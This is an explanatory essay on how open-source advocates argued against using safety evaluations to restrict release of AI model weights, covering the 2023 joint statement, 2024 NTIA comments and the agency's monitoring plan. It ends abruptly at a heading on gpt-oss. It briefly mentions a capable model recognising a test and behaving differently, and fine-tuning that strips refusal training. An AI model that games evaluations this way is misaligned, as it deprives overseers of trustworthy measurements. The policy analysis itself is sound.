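# Open-source advocates on using safety evaluations to limit the release of AI model weights

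## October 2023: the question of releasing weights and Mozilla's joint statement

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them private and let people use the model only through the company's servers. Since 2023 governments have considered whether developers should withhold the weights of powerful models that fail safety tests. Mozilla, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, which all work on open software or open AI, have opposed broad limits on release, though for different reasons. People from all four signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a short public letter of late October 2023.

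### Weights, hosted access and open source

With hosted access, a user sends a request to the developer's servers and gets an answer. The developer can filter requests, close the account of someone who misuses the model, or replace the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model on their own machine, where the developer can't see how it is used. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Fine-tuning lets a hospital adapt a general model to its own work. It also lets a malicious user add abilities or undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

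Releasing weights is also permanent. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made the fullest case for caution that autumn in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, and much of it rests on this point. They wrote that there is no "undo". If a developer later finds a flaw and issues a corrected version, nobody can make users switch to it, and those who want to exploit the flaw have good reason not to. They concluded that some models likely to appear in the near future would be too risky to open-source, at least initially, but did not claim that any existing model had reached that point.

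Seger and colleagues used "open-source" loosely, for any model that the public can freely obtain. An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, whether or not the developer also releases the training data and code. The Open Source Initiative defines open source AI as a system that anyone may use, study, modify and share for any purpose. Weights alone do not meet that standard. Tech Brew's *A new definition of open source AI could clarify an industry debate* (2024) reported that the Initiative's draft definition also called for the code that trains and runs the model. In October 2023 the Initiative had only begun work on its definition. The definition of open-source software requires source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify, and according to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, nobody was sure at the outset what that form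 was for an AI system. So when people argued about "open source AI" in 2023, they were often arguing about open weights.

### How a test could decide a release

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with harms such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed making such tests part of decisions about training and deployment. It listed nine capabilities to look for, including weapons acquisition, deception and a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. For cyber-offence, an evaluator would check whether the model can find a vulnerability, write code that exploits it and make good decisions once inside a network.

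Shevlane and colleagues proposed separate tests for what a model can do and what it tends to do. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues harmful ends itself. The assumption of misuse suits open weights particularly well, because anyone who downloads a model can train away its tendency to refuse.

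*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes two common kinds of safety test. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions than a model already judged safe enough to release, that is some evidence for releasing it too. A bottleneck assessment looks for the particular skill that experts believe attackers lack and would need to cause serious harm.

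An evaluation-based limit turns such results into a rule about release. Suppose evaluators measure how much a model helps people with basic technical training who want to make a biological weapon. The rule would set in advance how much help is too much. If a model exceeded that threshold, its developer could not release the weights for download but might still offer hosted access with safeguards. Several companies have adopted voluntary policies with the same structure. Most of the policies compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, set capability thresholds and check test results against them. A legal limit would also bind developers that have not adopted such a policy.

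The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, describes how safety evaluations could limit a model's release. It lists practices for developers without mandating any of them. One is to base thresholds on observations specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. Another is to try small or reversible deployments before large or irreversible ones, and the paper's example of an irreversible deployment is open-sourcing.

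A test for open weights has to cover what other people could turn the model into, as well as the model its developer finished. Seger and colleagues give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose first version shipped with a safety filter that users easily switched off. Its developer, Stability AI, later removed inappropriate images from the training data instead. Seger and colleagues and the UK government therefore wanted testers to be able to fine-tune a model before its release. But the British paper conceded that the science of evaluation was "nascent", and that no predefined set of tests was likely to catch every identified risk reliably enough. That is a problem for anyone who wants a test to settle the matter, because a developer can release a withheld model later but cannot undo a mistaken release.

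Any threshold also needs a baseline, which here is what closed models and existing tools already allow. The risk that releasing weights adds to that baseline is usually called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) later developed this measure into a framework.

### Four organisations with a stake in openness

Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, is both a non-profit foundation and a technology company. In March 2023, Surman and Draief (2023) announced its plan to build open-source AI tools independently of the large technology firms in *Mozilla wants to do for A.I. what it did for web browsers*. Hugging Face runs a platform where developers post open models, so a bar on posting some of them would directly affect its business. EleutherAI is a research organisation that trains and releases language models, so a limit could apply to its own work. The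 Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the definition of open-source software and has a stake in what "open" comes to mean in law. Gizmodo's *What Does Open Source AI Actually Mean* reported the group's hope that its definition of open-source AI would guide international regulation.

They all therefore had a stake in the question, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong. The companies on the other side that sell hosted access had a stake in it too.

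### The American order and the British summit

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which defined a class of "dual-use foundation models". A foundation model is a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks. To qualify as dual-use, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating powerful cyberattacks. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform such tasks, a provision evidently written with fine-tuning in mind. Safeguards did not exempt a model.

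Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until the Commerce Department wrote better criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds determined only which companies had to report, and they were based on the size of the training run rather than on what the finished model could do. A company whose model did badly in red-teaming could still publish the weights once it had reported the result.

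The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights, and on possible voluntary or regulatory policies. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which asked for comments in February 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that a new order rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025.

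Two days after Biden signed the executive order, the AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries and the European Union agreed on a declaration about the risks of the most advanced models, according to the UK government (2023). Open release came up repeatedly. One roundtable, chaired by Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, acknowledged that open models bring transparency and help research, but its summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) describes a model with dangerous capabilities as "impossible to withdraw" after release. In remarks quoted in ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, Zeng recalled how much his generation of computer scientists had gained from Linux, but doubted whether the same approach could continue for very large models. Another roundtable advised discussing open and closed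 release "but not too heatedly".

### The joint statement

Mozilla's joint statement appeared the same week. Its signatories concede that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. But they argue that the same is true of proprietary technology, and that experience shows public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call the idea that tight proprietary control is the only way to prevent society-wide harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

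That strong wording is aimed at the claim that proprietary control is the only path to safety, which Seger and colleagues had not made. They argued that *some* highly capable models should stay closed, at least for a time, which is compatible with believing there are other paths to safety. Closed models can also be abused, but that settles little, because the dispute is over how much risk a release adds and whether anyone can act once harm appears. Hosted access plainly has an advantage on the second point.

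The appeal to scrutiny is stronger. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), a post of 7 November about the letter and the summit, gives the example of critical bugs that open source had already caught in tools for AI development. Those bugs were in ordinary software, which a maintainer can patch. Seger and colleagues had argued that flaws in models take longer to study and are often hard to fix, and that fixes may never reach the copies already in circulation. Mark Surman, president of the Mozilla Foundation, gave a more relevant example the next day in a submission to the US Senate. Surman (2023) wrote in *AI Insight Forum* that researchers using open models had found a way to test the safety filters of proprietary chatbots and so exposed a possible line of attack. The finding is useful because companies can defend against an attack they know about. It also points to a risk, and NTIA's request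 for comment in the Federal Register (2024) cited the same research in support of the worry that open models help people attack closed ones.

The signatories also warn that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation can concentrate power and so hurt competition and innovation. They do not identify the wrong kind, but Mozilla did a week later, when it objected to licences for large language models. Surman told the senators that a restrictive licensing regime would turn a few dominant companies into AI's gatekeepers. This objection fits licensing better than it fits an evaluation-based limit, because a licence controls who may build or offer models at all, while an evaluation-based limit applies to a particular model because of what it can do. Such a limit could still favour large firms if the tests were expensive, but that is a separate argument, which the signatories do not make.

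The letter ends with three goals that openness should serve: independent research into what models can do and what harm they cause; public accountability, with regulators adopting tools to monitor large AI systems; and lower barriers for newcomers who want to build responsible AI. These goals do not depend equally on public weights. Regulators can monitor a system whose weights are not public, and Seger and colleagues proposed special access for researchers and auditors as a partial substitute in research. Newcomers need public weights more, because a small company that builds on someone else's hosted model remains dependent on the host's terms. But Seger and colleagues doubted even this benefit, because the cost of computing would keep most open-source groups from competing at the frontier.

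Mozilla counted more than 1,500 signatories by 7 November 2023, and the letter's undated page shows 1,821 signatures. The signatories were unusually varied. Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI worked for companies that release large open models. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute and Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League came from groups that campaign against harms done by the technology industry. Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, also signed. Signatories from the four organisations included Surman, Julien Chaumond and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative.

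For all these people to sign it, the letter had to omit a good deal. It does not mention evaluations or thresholds, or discuss fine-tuning or the permanence of a release, the two points on which the case for caution mostly rests. The signatories say they hold different views on how open source AI "should be managed and released", which is the question an evaluation-based limit would answer, so a signature is poor evidence of opposition to such a limit. Marietje Schaake of Stanford, who signed, chaired a roundtable at Bletchley Park that called for better and more comprehensive evaluations. Meta and Mistral AI, whose staff signed, joined governments there in agreeing that models need testing for harmful capabilities before and after deployment, as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records. That agreement did not say what should happen to a model found to have such capabilities.

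Surman came closest to an answer in the Senate submission, writing that it was acceptable to require every project, open or not, to meet "minimum criteria of responsible release", and that this was different from effectively banning open source over hypothetical future harms. The submission does not list the criteria, so it is unclear whether a test for dangerous capabilities could be one of them.

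## March 2024: what each group told the US government

Surman's Senate submission left open the criteria for a responsible release. The groups could be more specific after 21 February 2024, when NTIA, a US government agency, requested public comment in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA asked which evaluations, if any, could help determine the risks and benefits of releasing a model's weights. It also asked how those risks compare with the risks of closed models and other software, whether training compute was a useful threshold, and whether platforms such as Hugging Face should host models that fail safety standards. Comments were due by 27 March. NTIA used the 332 responses in its July report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

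### Hugging Face: tests are not ready to govern models

Hugging Face told the agency outright that evaluations were too immature to be used to govern models. It said this near the end of a 20-page filing, and most of its reasons are spread across its earlier answers.

Hugging Face called the evaluation of specific risks an open research area. Organisations disagree about which risks deserve priority, and researchers have criticised widely used benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule) for giving insufficient or even misleading results. The study Hugging Face cited for this concerns dialect prejudice in language models. Most of its other examples concern social bias, memorised text or general performance, and none tests whether a model helps with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Hugging Face was therefore extending a well-documented problem to dangerous-capability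 evaluations, which it did not examine. This was a reasonable guess, since those evaluations were newer and fewer people had checked them.

Hugging Face noted that common evaluations are sensitive to implementation details, and cited two posts about its own public leaderboard of language models. Anyone who gives a model a multiple-choice test, for example, has to decide how to word the questions, how many worked examples to include and what counts as an answer. Testing a hosted model is harder still, because the provider can change the model at any time or edit the tester's prompts before the model receives them. These problems are serious for a rule with a threshold, because two competent laboratories could put the same model on opposite sides of it. A regulator could make the results consistent by prescribing one exact procedure, but they could still be wrong.

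Hugging Face also distrusted tests that developers run on their own models, warning that these may understate a model's limitations and harms, often unintentionally. A company may choose a flattering metric, or report results for a different version from the one it sells. It may also fail to remove test questions from the training data, so that the model partly recites answers it has already seen. A release threshold would add another incentive to skew results, since a developer that wanted to publish its weights would benefit from a low score on dangerous capabilities. But this is mainly an argument for outside testing, since a government could write a limit that counted only independent results.

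Hugging Face, drawing on its own moderation, argued that even a sound test misses the context in which people build and use a model. When it decided whether a model could stay on the platform, it looked at the type of model, the training data, the documentation and the way the project was run, as well as test results. It had limited the use of GPT-4chan, a model whose training made it disproportionately likely to produce harassing text, and of models that copied a person's voice or likeness without consent. So the company does restrict some weights. Its approach works well for a model with one evident purpose, but a general model has many uses, and a developer who publishes its weights gives up control over the context in which people use it.

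When NTIA asked about compute thresholds, Hugging Face rejected those too, because no single variable gives a robust picture of what a model can do. It then wrote that evaluations should "eventually" play a major role in governing models but are "not currently mature or robust enough to serve this purpose". Hugging Face therefore objected to relying on evaluations for now but accepted that they could one day help to govern models. It named no standard for deciding when they would be ready.

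Hugging Face added that better tests will require access to open models. Measuring a model's energy use means running it on controlled hardware, and tests for memorised text or covert bias can need access to a model's internal workings that hosted services do not consistently give. Developing a new test is also much cheaper on a local copy, and Hugging Face had developed its tests for bias in image generators this way before applying them to commercial systems. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, MLCommons, a consortium that develops benchmarks, told NTIA that open weights, together with open data and code, let outsiders see exactly what a safety benchmark measures.

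If that is right, a broad limit on release would slow the research that could make the limit reliable. But this argument supports access only for researchers, not for everyone. Hugging Face made the distinction itself in its first answer, writing that an independent organisation could grant access for specific research projects and so achieve breadth without scale. Hugging Face wanted open models "substantially similar" to commercial ones, and a slightly older or weaker release might often be similar enough.

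### What Hugging Face proposed, and what it conceded

Hugging Face recommended starting with voluntary reporting instead of a threshold. Developers would disclose which replicable evaluations they had run, across a range of risks, rather than the results of red-teaming. Others can repeat and check these evaluations, whereas red-teaming results depend heavily on who took part. The company expected this reporting to build regulators' expertise and strengthen the field of evaluation. Firmer duties would depend on how people used a model. All commercial products would face transparency requirements, and models that run on a lot of cloud computing would face extra scrutiny, including security audits. Hugging Face suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology look after metrics and standards.

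The scheme focuses mainly on commercial use and large-scale deployment. A developer that gave away its model's weights and ran no service would face fairly light duties, however capable the model. Voluntary reporting also would not stop a developer from publishing the weights after finding a dangerous capability.

Hugging Face also recommended two practices from its own platform. It requires documentation for anything with more than 10,000 downloads, and it lets developers gate their models. The developer of a gated model decides who may download the weights and can require those users to agree not to share them. This preserves some of the control that hosted access gives, but only while every approved user keeps the agreement. If someone discovers a danger after release, a platform can add a warning, gate the model or remove it. Hugging Face said that these steps could drastically reduce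 a model's availability, but conceded that they do not work for models that people share directly between their own computers.

It was unusually precise about when open weights are riskier than hosted access. Any model, in its account, makes matters worse if it opens a new line of attack, lowers the cost of attacking and gives attackers something they could not build for themselves. Three further conditions make the open version the more dangerous one:

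- the attacker needs a kind of fine-tuning that the hosted service does not offer;
- software can easily recognise the harmful output as harmful;
- the host's safeguards withstand basic attempts to get round them.

The last two conditions require a host that can notice misuse and stop it. If the host cannot, perhaps because the malware its model writes looks like ordinary code, keeping the weights private protects nobody. This test is fair, but more models will meet its conditions as closed developers improve their safeguards, which will strengthen the case for withholding dangerous weights.

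### The joint letter: evidence first

Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights campaign group, organised a joint response. On 25 March they sent Gina Raimondo, the Secretary of Commerce, a letter titled *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). The 23 organisations and 24 academics who signed it included EleutherAI and the Open Source Initiative, but not Hugging Face.

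The signatories object to acting before there is evidence, but they do not call evaluations immature. They want officials to establish what risk open models add, then choose a remedy that fits the particular harm. They also ask the government to work with open-source developers on better standards for testing and releasing open models.

*Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* warned mainly about export controls, which Commerce Department officials had said they were discussing for language models. Anyone abroad can download weights from a public website, so a broad export control could amount to a ban on publication. The document argued that such a control could hold back safety testing and harm small firms, and might not work. It added that the control might also violate the First Amendment, since American courts have treated the source code of encryption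 software as protected speech. The First Amendment argument would also apply to a limit based on safety evaluations, but it is uncertain. One of the courts quoted in the document protected source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It is less clear that people exchange ideas through model weights, which are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

They preferred enforcing existing law, for example on civil rights and unfair trade. Mozilla (2024) said more bluntly in a post about the letter that policy should focus on applications of AI more than on models. A footnote to the letter gives an example from biology, where the government can have suppliers of biological sequences screen their customers. This check works because someone who wants to make a pathogen has to buy materials, whereas someone who uses a downloaded model to write malware may not need a supplier.

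### How to measure the risk that open weights add

The signatories turned to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, for the evidence they wanted. The paper sets out a method for assessing marginal risk. A group of 21 researchers summarised the method and its results for NTIA in Stanford HAI's *Request for Comment on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative signed that filing in a personal capacity, and Kapoor signed the joint letter, so the research and the advocacy came partly from the same people.

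The letter's own example is the claim that open models make disinformation campaigns easier to run. The signatories reply that one has to compare this with how easy such campaigns already are with a closed image generator like DALL-E 3, or with Photoshop. Applied to that claim, the method would go roughly like this:

1. Describe the threat. Suppose a political operative uses an open image generator to fake photographs of a rival candidate and spreads them on social media.
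2. Describe the background, meaning the attacks and defences that already exist. The operative could make the fakes in Photoshop, and social media companies already take some fakes down.
3. Look for evidence of marginal risk. Does the campaign deceive more people with the open model than it would have done without it? The signatories quote Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that the cost of making disinformation is not what limits its success. If so, cheaper fakes change little.
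4. Judge how well society can withstand whatever risk remains, for instance by improving the detection of fakes.
5. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One here is that persuading people to believe a fake stays harder than producing it.

Kapoor and colleagues reviewed existing studies of seven kinds of misuse: spear-phishing (scam messages tailored to the victim), cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice cloning, non-consensual intimate images, and child sexual abuse material. The Stanford HAI filing reports that they found no persuasive evidence of marginal risk in six of the seven. The studies in those six areas had left out parts of the analysis, such as what attackers can do with existing technology or how defences will adapt. The exception was child sexual abuse material, where David Thiel and colleagues had completed the whole analysis in 2023 and found a marginal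 risk that nobody had satisfactorily addressed. In their own preliminary assessments, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for the automated discovery of software vulnerabilities, partly because AI also helps defenders, and considerable for non-consensual intimate images.

The result for the six areas describes the quality of the studies, and a study that makes no comparison cannot show that a risk is small. The researchers wrote that concern about misuse was warranted, but that the evidence was too limited for a decisive recommendation and that requirements on developers should wait for more evidence. The disagreement is therefore about who should bear the burden of proof. The letter's signatories place it on the government, which has to show that open release adds risk, while those who stress that a release is permanent would place it on the developer.

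The limits that governments were considering were also poorly suited to the two harms with the best evidence. Hugging Face, which likewise ranked non-consensual intimate imagery as the most pressing risk, pointed out that the most worrying models are far smaller than the proposed thresholds for dual-use models, and that people with moderate resources could train them from scratch. A limit on the largest models would not cover them. This is a good argument against treating such a limit as a general answer to the harms of open models, but it doesn't settle whether a future model that could help make a biological weapon should be available for download.

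The marginal-risk argument is also hard to combine with Hugging Face's. The third step of the marginal-risk argument usually requires an evaluation, such as a comparison of what people can do with and without a model. If evaluations are too immature to justify a limit, they also can't show that the marginal risk is low. Someone who holds both views can postpone a limit indefinitely unless the tests improve. Stanford HAI and Hugging Face both asked the government to pay for improving them.

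### EleutherAI and Mozilla on the costs of restriction

EleutherAI told NTIA that restrictions on open-weight models are costly and bring comparatively little benefit, in the wording of the Open Source Initiative's one-paragraph summary of the filing. The summary does not explain why restrictions would achieve so little, but it lists benefits of openness. People close to where a model is used can control what it does, study its behaviour as it runs, and check its training data for signs that the model is unsafe for their purpose. Open models are also cheaper to run, and they suit hospitals and government offices that cannot send private records to another company.

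Most of these benefits come from models that an evaluation-based limit would never affect. A hospital, for example, does not need the most capable model to summarise patient notes. The drawbacks EleutherAI describes are therefore a strong argument against a broad restriction but a much weaker one against a narrow restriction.

EleutherAI's filing also bears on the other half of the claim, that restrictions would bring little benefit. In a passage that NTIA quotes in its report, EleutherAI wrote that the lag between closed models and equally good open ones is hard to predict, because open developers mostly lack money and a few rich backers could withdraw their funding at any time. Biderman, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, had urged senators to increase funding for open research. But if the strongest open models depend on a few rich backers, a rule that bound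 those backers could delay dangerous open models considerably. Restrictions would achieve least where many developers in many countries could release an equivalent model.

Mozilla also sent its own filing. According to Mozilla, it explained the different dimensions of openness, argued that openness supports competition, science and independent scrutiny, and warned that ill-conceived rules could endanger American leadership in technology. Mozilla also promised to answer the claim that open models carry "unknown unknown" security risks, which nobody can yet name. NTIA quotes only one line from the filing, which says that debates about safety and open source AI "should center marginal risk". Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security also recommended marginal risk as the measure.

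Mozilla differs from the other groups in its suspicion of the companies that ask for limits. In its post about the letter, Mozilla wrote that firms which cite fears of misuse have "a clear agenda to stifle competition" and to limit oversight. This argument supports checking those firms' evidence through independent evaluations, but it doesn't justify rejecting the evidence.

### The Open Source Initiative and its definition

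The Open Source Initiative's eight-page *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) is mostly about the success of open-source software, why the old definition of open source does not cover AI, and the process of writing a new one. The Initiative asks the government to encourage open source AI "to the greatest extent possible". The paper does not discuss whether safety evaluations are mature or what should happen to a model that fails one.

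In its filing, the Open Source Initiative quotes a draft that sets out the four freedoms to use, study, modify and share a system, and specifies that nobody should have to ask permission to use it. The group's clearest policy view in the filing follows from this: it opposes field-of-use restrictions, which are licence terms that forbid certain uses. It credits much of the success of open-source software to the absence of such terms, and wants AI to follow the same rule as far as is practical.

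An evaluation-based limit differs from a licence term because it applies before anyone receives the model. But the four freedoms do conflict with the compromises between full release and none. A developer worried about a test result might publish the weights under a licence that forbids work on weapons, or give them only to approved researchers. Neither release would count as open source AI, because the first restricts what people can use the model for and the second makes them ask permission. Hugging Face recommends gating to balance access and risk, but a gated model is not open source under the Initiative's definition.

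The Open Source Initiative acknowledged in its filing that openness does not automatically make a system ethical, right or just, and that there is "an ongoing tension between something being open and being safe". The filing offers no way to resolve that tension, and neither does the final definition of open source AI, which the Initiative adopted in October 2024. The definition keeps the four freedoms and sets no safety condition, so a system can qualify however dangerous its capabilities are. That is defensible because the definition is meant to identify open source AI, not to determine when to release it. It would become a problem if a legislature exempted open source AI from a safety rule and relied on the definition alone to decide which models were exempt.

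The four groups put different arguments to the government:

| Group | Main argument in March 2024 | Does it call evaluations immature? |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Test results vary with the set-up and miss the context of use; start with voluntary reporting | Yes, for governing models |
| Mozilla | Openness aids competition, science and scrutiny; policy should start from marginal risk | Not in the joint letter or its summary of its own filing |
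| EleutherAI | Restrictions cost much and achieve little | Not in the joint letter or the Open Source Initiative's summary of its filing |
| Open Source Initiative | Government should encourage open source AI, with no limits on field of use | No |

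## July 2024 to 2025: the government's answer, the objections and new tests

In July 2024 NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open weights for the time being. The agency thought there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were appropriate or that they never would be. Advocates of openness got the outcome they wanted, but NTIA had not found open weights safe, and it kept the option of restricting them later.

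### Monitoring, with restriction held in reserve

NTIA measured marginal risk, as most commenters had recommended. It counted a risk of open weights only if that risk was greater than with closed models of the same class, with smaller models or other technologies, and with weights already public. But it added that the existence of one unsafe system does not make it wise to distribute another.

The agency also saw a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so evidence of a dangerous capability might arrive only after the weights are public. NTIA's solution was to watch closed models, which usually reach a capability first. It called the time that open models take to catch up the "policymaking runway". NTIA's *Recommendations*, the policy chapter of the report, sets out a cycle for using that time:

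1. Collect evidence. Officials would encourage or, where they had the authority, require audits of the most capable closed models. For each risk they would choose warning signs, a threshold and possible responses.
2. Evaluate it. They would compare the warning signs with the thresholds and estimate how soon open models would catch up.
3. Act. If the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits, they could restrict access to weights or intervene elsewhere.

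If a closed model began to give novices real help with a dangerous pathogen, officials would check the result against the threshold and estimate how long they had before equivalent open weights appeared. They would then decide whether to keep those weights off the public internet or control the physical materials instead.

NTIA had therefore accepted the basic idea of using evaluations to limit the release of weights, though not its use in 2024. It also recommended criteria for deciding which models should be tested before their weights become public. But the plan had two weaknesses. NTIA acknowledged that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. And officials would have time to prepare only while closed models lead, so they would have none if an open developer reached a dangerous capability first.

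Mozilla's *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, posted the same week, welcomed the decision not to restrict model weights and the focus on marginal risk. Mozilla also supported the plan to collect evidence, and quoted without objection NTIA's view that restrictions might one day be appropriate. It asked for investment in open source AI and for help in developing norms of responsible release. The post did not say what should happen if monitoring revealed a dangerous capability.

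### Mozilla on testing and reporting rules

In September 2024, Mozilla commented on draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about the misuse of dual-use models. The draft set seven objectives for developers. Mozilla called three of them "fundamentally misaligned" with open-source AI: preventing the theft of weights, managing the risk of misuse before deployment, and responding to misuse afterwards.

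The second of these comes closest to an evaluation-based limit. Mozilla pointed out that an open project may keep its weights public throughout development, and that the people who deploy the model usually have no connection with its developer. "Before deployment" therefore does not specify when testing should happen or who is responsible for it. This is a real difficulty for a rule tied to deployment, but a rule tied to the first publication of finished weights would avoid most of it, because somebody has to upload them. On the third objective, Mozilla noted that a developer cannot monitor a model that other people run on their own machines, which is also a reason for more care before release.

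Mozilla asked NIST for open benchmarks, red-teaming by the wider community, and a definition of misuse risk as marginal rather than absolute. It did not say that evaluations were immature. It wanted the guidance to describe "gradients of access", from a chat interface to a full download, and the risks of each. It also wanted lighter requirements for smaller projects, though it conceded that lighter requirements might add risk.

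One of Mozilla's suggestions, to define misuse as a violation of a model's licence or terms of service, would have undermined the guidance. Open source AI, as the Open Source Initiative defines it, is free for anyone to use for any purpose, so hardly anything a person did with such a model would count as misuse under Mozilla's definition.

In October Mozilla commented on a rule, proposed by the Commerce Department's export bureau, that would require developers of the most advanced models to report their plans every quarter. Mozilla mostly asked for clarity, for example about what the rule would require of a volunteer whose spare-time project later crossed the reporting threshold. It also wanted the bureau to review its thresholds at least every six months and suggested that it collect more information, including the results of red-teaming for bias, security vulnerabilities and "other concrete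 harms". Mozilla reserved its opposition for export controls on open models, which it called a blunt instrument.

### Who should bear the burden of proof

Hugging Face argues that evaluations are too immature to govern models. This argument also weakens any claim that a test has shown a model to be safe, and a developer cannot reverse a mistaken release.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, based its filing to NTIA on this point. MIRI (2024) wanted developers to release weights only if they could be confident that the release would not cause significant harm. It thought developers should have to answer three questions rigorously before anyone relied on their evaluations: whether the tests bring out everything the model can do, whether the test tasks measure the dangerous abilities they stand for, and whether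 those abilities cover all the ways the model could cause unacceptable harm.

MIRI thought nobody could yet answer them. People keep finding better ways to prompt and fine-tune models, so a model that passes today may be able to do more next year, when its weights are already public. A capable model might also recognise a test and behave differently. MIRI and Hugging Face therefore largely agree about the state of testing but disagree about what to do in the meantime.

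MIRI's standard, if applied strictly, would keep the weights of any powerful model private indefinitely, since MIRI also wrote that there is no way to know the true limits of a model's capabilities. But MIRI meant the standard mainly for future systems. It believed that current models probably could not cause a catastrophe, and saw their value to researchers as a reason to make them more open.

Caleb Withers (2024) of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, gave another reason to doubt a reassuring test in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*. A hostile state may hold data that testers lack, such as unpublished methods of breaking into computers, and if it fine-tuned a downloaded model on that data, the model could become more dangerous than anything the testers had produced. Withers also doubted the comparison with open-source software, because public scrutiny can help people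 fix flaws in code but does not stop someone from deliberately misusing a powerful model.

Advocates of openness reply that withholding weights also does harm. NTIA listed several harms from restrictions, including less insight into advanced models, slower research on safety and bias, and the movement of investment and talent to more permissive countries. It thought these harms might be smaller if the restrictions were narrow.

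They also reply that an American restriction would leave the risk in place if developers abroad released equivalent weights. But in 2024 Withers expected rising costs and growing secrecy to widen the gap between open and closed models, which would have made such substitutes scarcer.

The third reply is that open weights help research on safety testing, as Hugging Face and MLCommons both told NTIA. MIRI agreed that open models are useful to researchers but proposed that the government fund limited access for researchers instead. Somebody would then have to choose who gets access, and unexpected contributors would probably be excluded.

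### A worked example: errors and their costs

An invented example shows how the quality of a test and the costs of error combine. Suppose developers want to publish the weights of 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones. A rule that withholds every flagged model would on average have these results:

| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
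|---|---|---|
| Withheld | 4 | 9.5 |
| Released | 1 | 85.5 |

More than two-thirds of the withheld models are harmless. Whether the rule is still better than free release depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *D* be the harm from releasing one dangerous model and *H* the harm from withholding one harmless model. Free release leads to a total harm of 5*D*, and the rule leads to *D* + 9.5*H*. Counting only these effects, the rule is better when 4*D* is greater than 9.5*H*, or when releasing one dangerous model does more than about 2.4 times as much harm as withholding one harmless model.

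Withholding all 100 models would cause a loss of 95*H*. *D* must be more than 85.5 times *H* for this to be better than using the test. If *D* is between 2.4 and 85.5 times *H*, the test is worth using despite its errors.

If the test is much worse, catching only 40% of the dangerous models and flagging 30% of the harmless ones, the range in which it is worth using shrinks to where *D* is between about 14 and 22 times *H*. If the test is no better than chance, the range disappears. Officials must then either release everything or withhold everything, and withholding is better if *D* is more than 19 times *H*. Officials therefore have good reason not to use a bad test, but its inaccuracy is not by itself a reason to release the models.

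The advocates' replies are mostly about *D* and *H*. If attackers could cause half the harm anyway with a substitute, withholding a dangerous model would prevent only half of *D*, and the first threshold would double to about 4.8. *H* is larger if withholding a model badly hurts research and competition. But a developer can release a harmless model later, so *H* may be only the loss from a delay. MIRI, which worries about human extinction, in effect puts *D* so high that even a good test might not justify release.

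Real regulators would know none of these numbers. They could not measure how many dangerous models a test catches without models already known to be dangerous. Better evaluations would narrow the dispute, but people who agreed on a test's accuracy could still disagree about whether to use it.

### A release decision that used tests: gpt-oss

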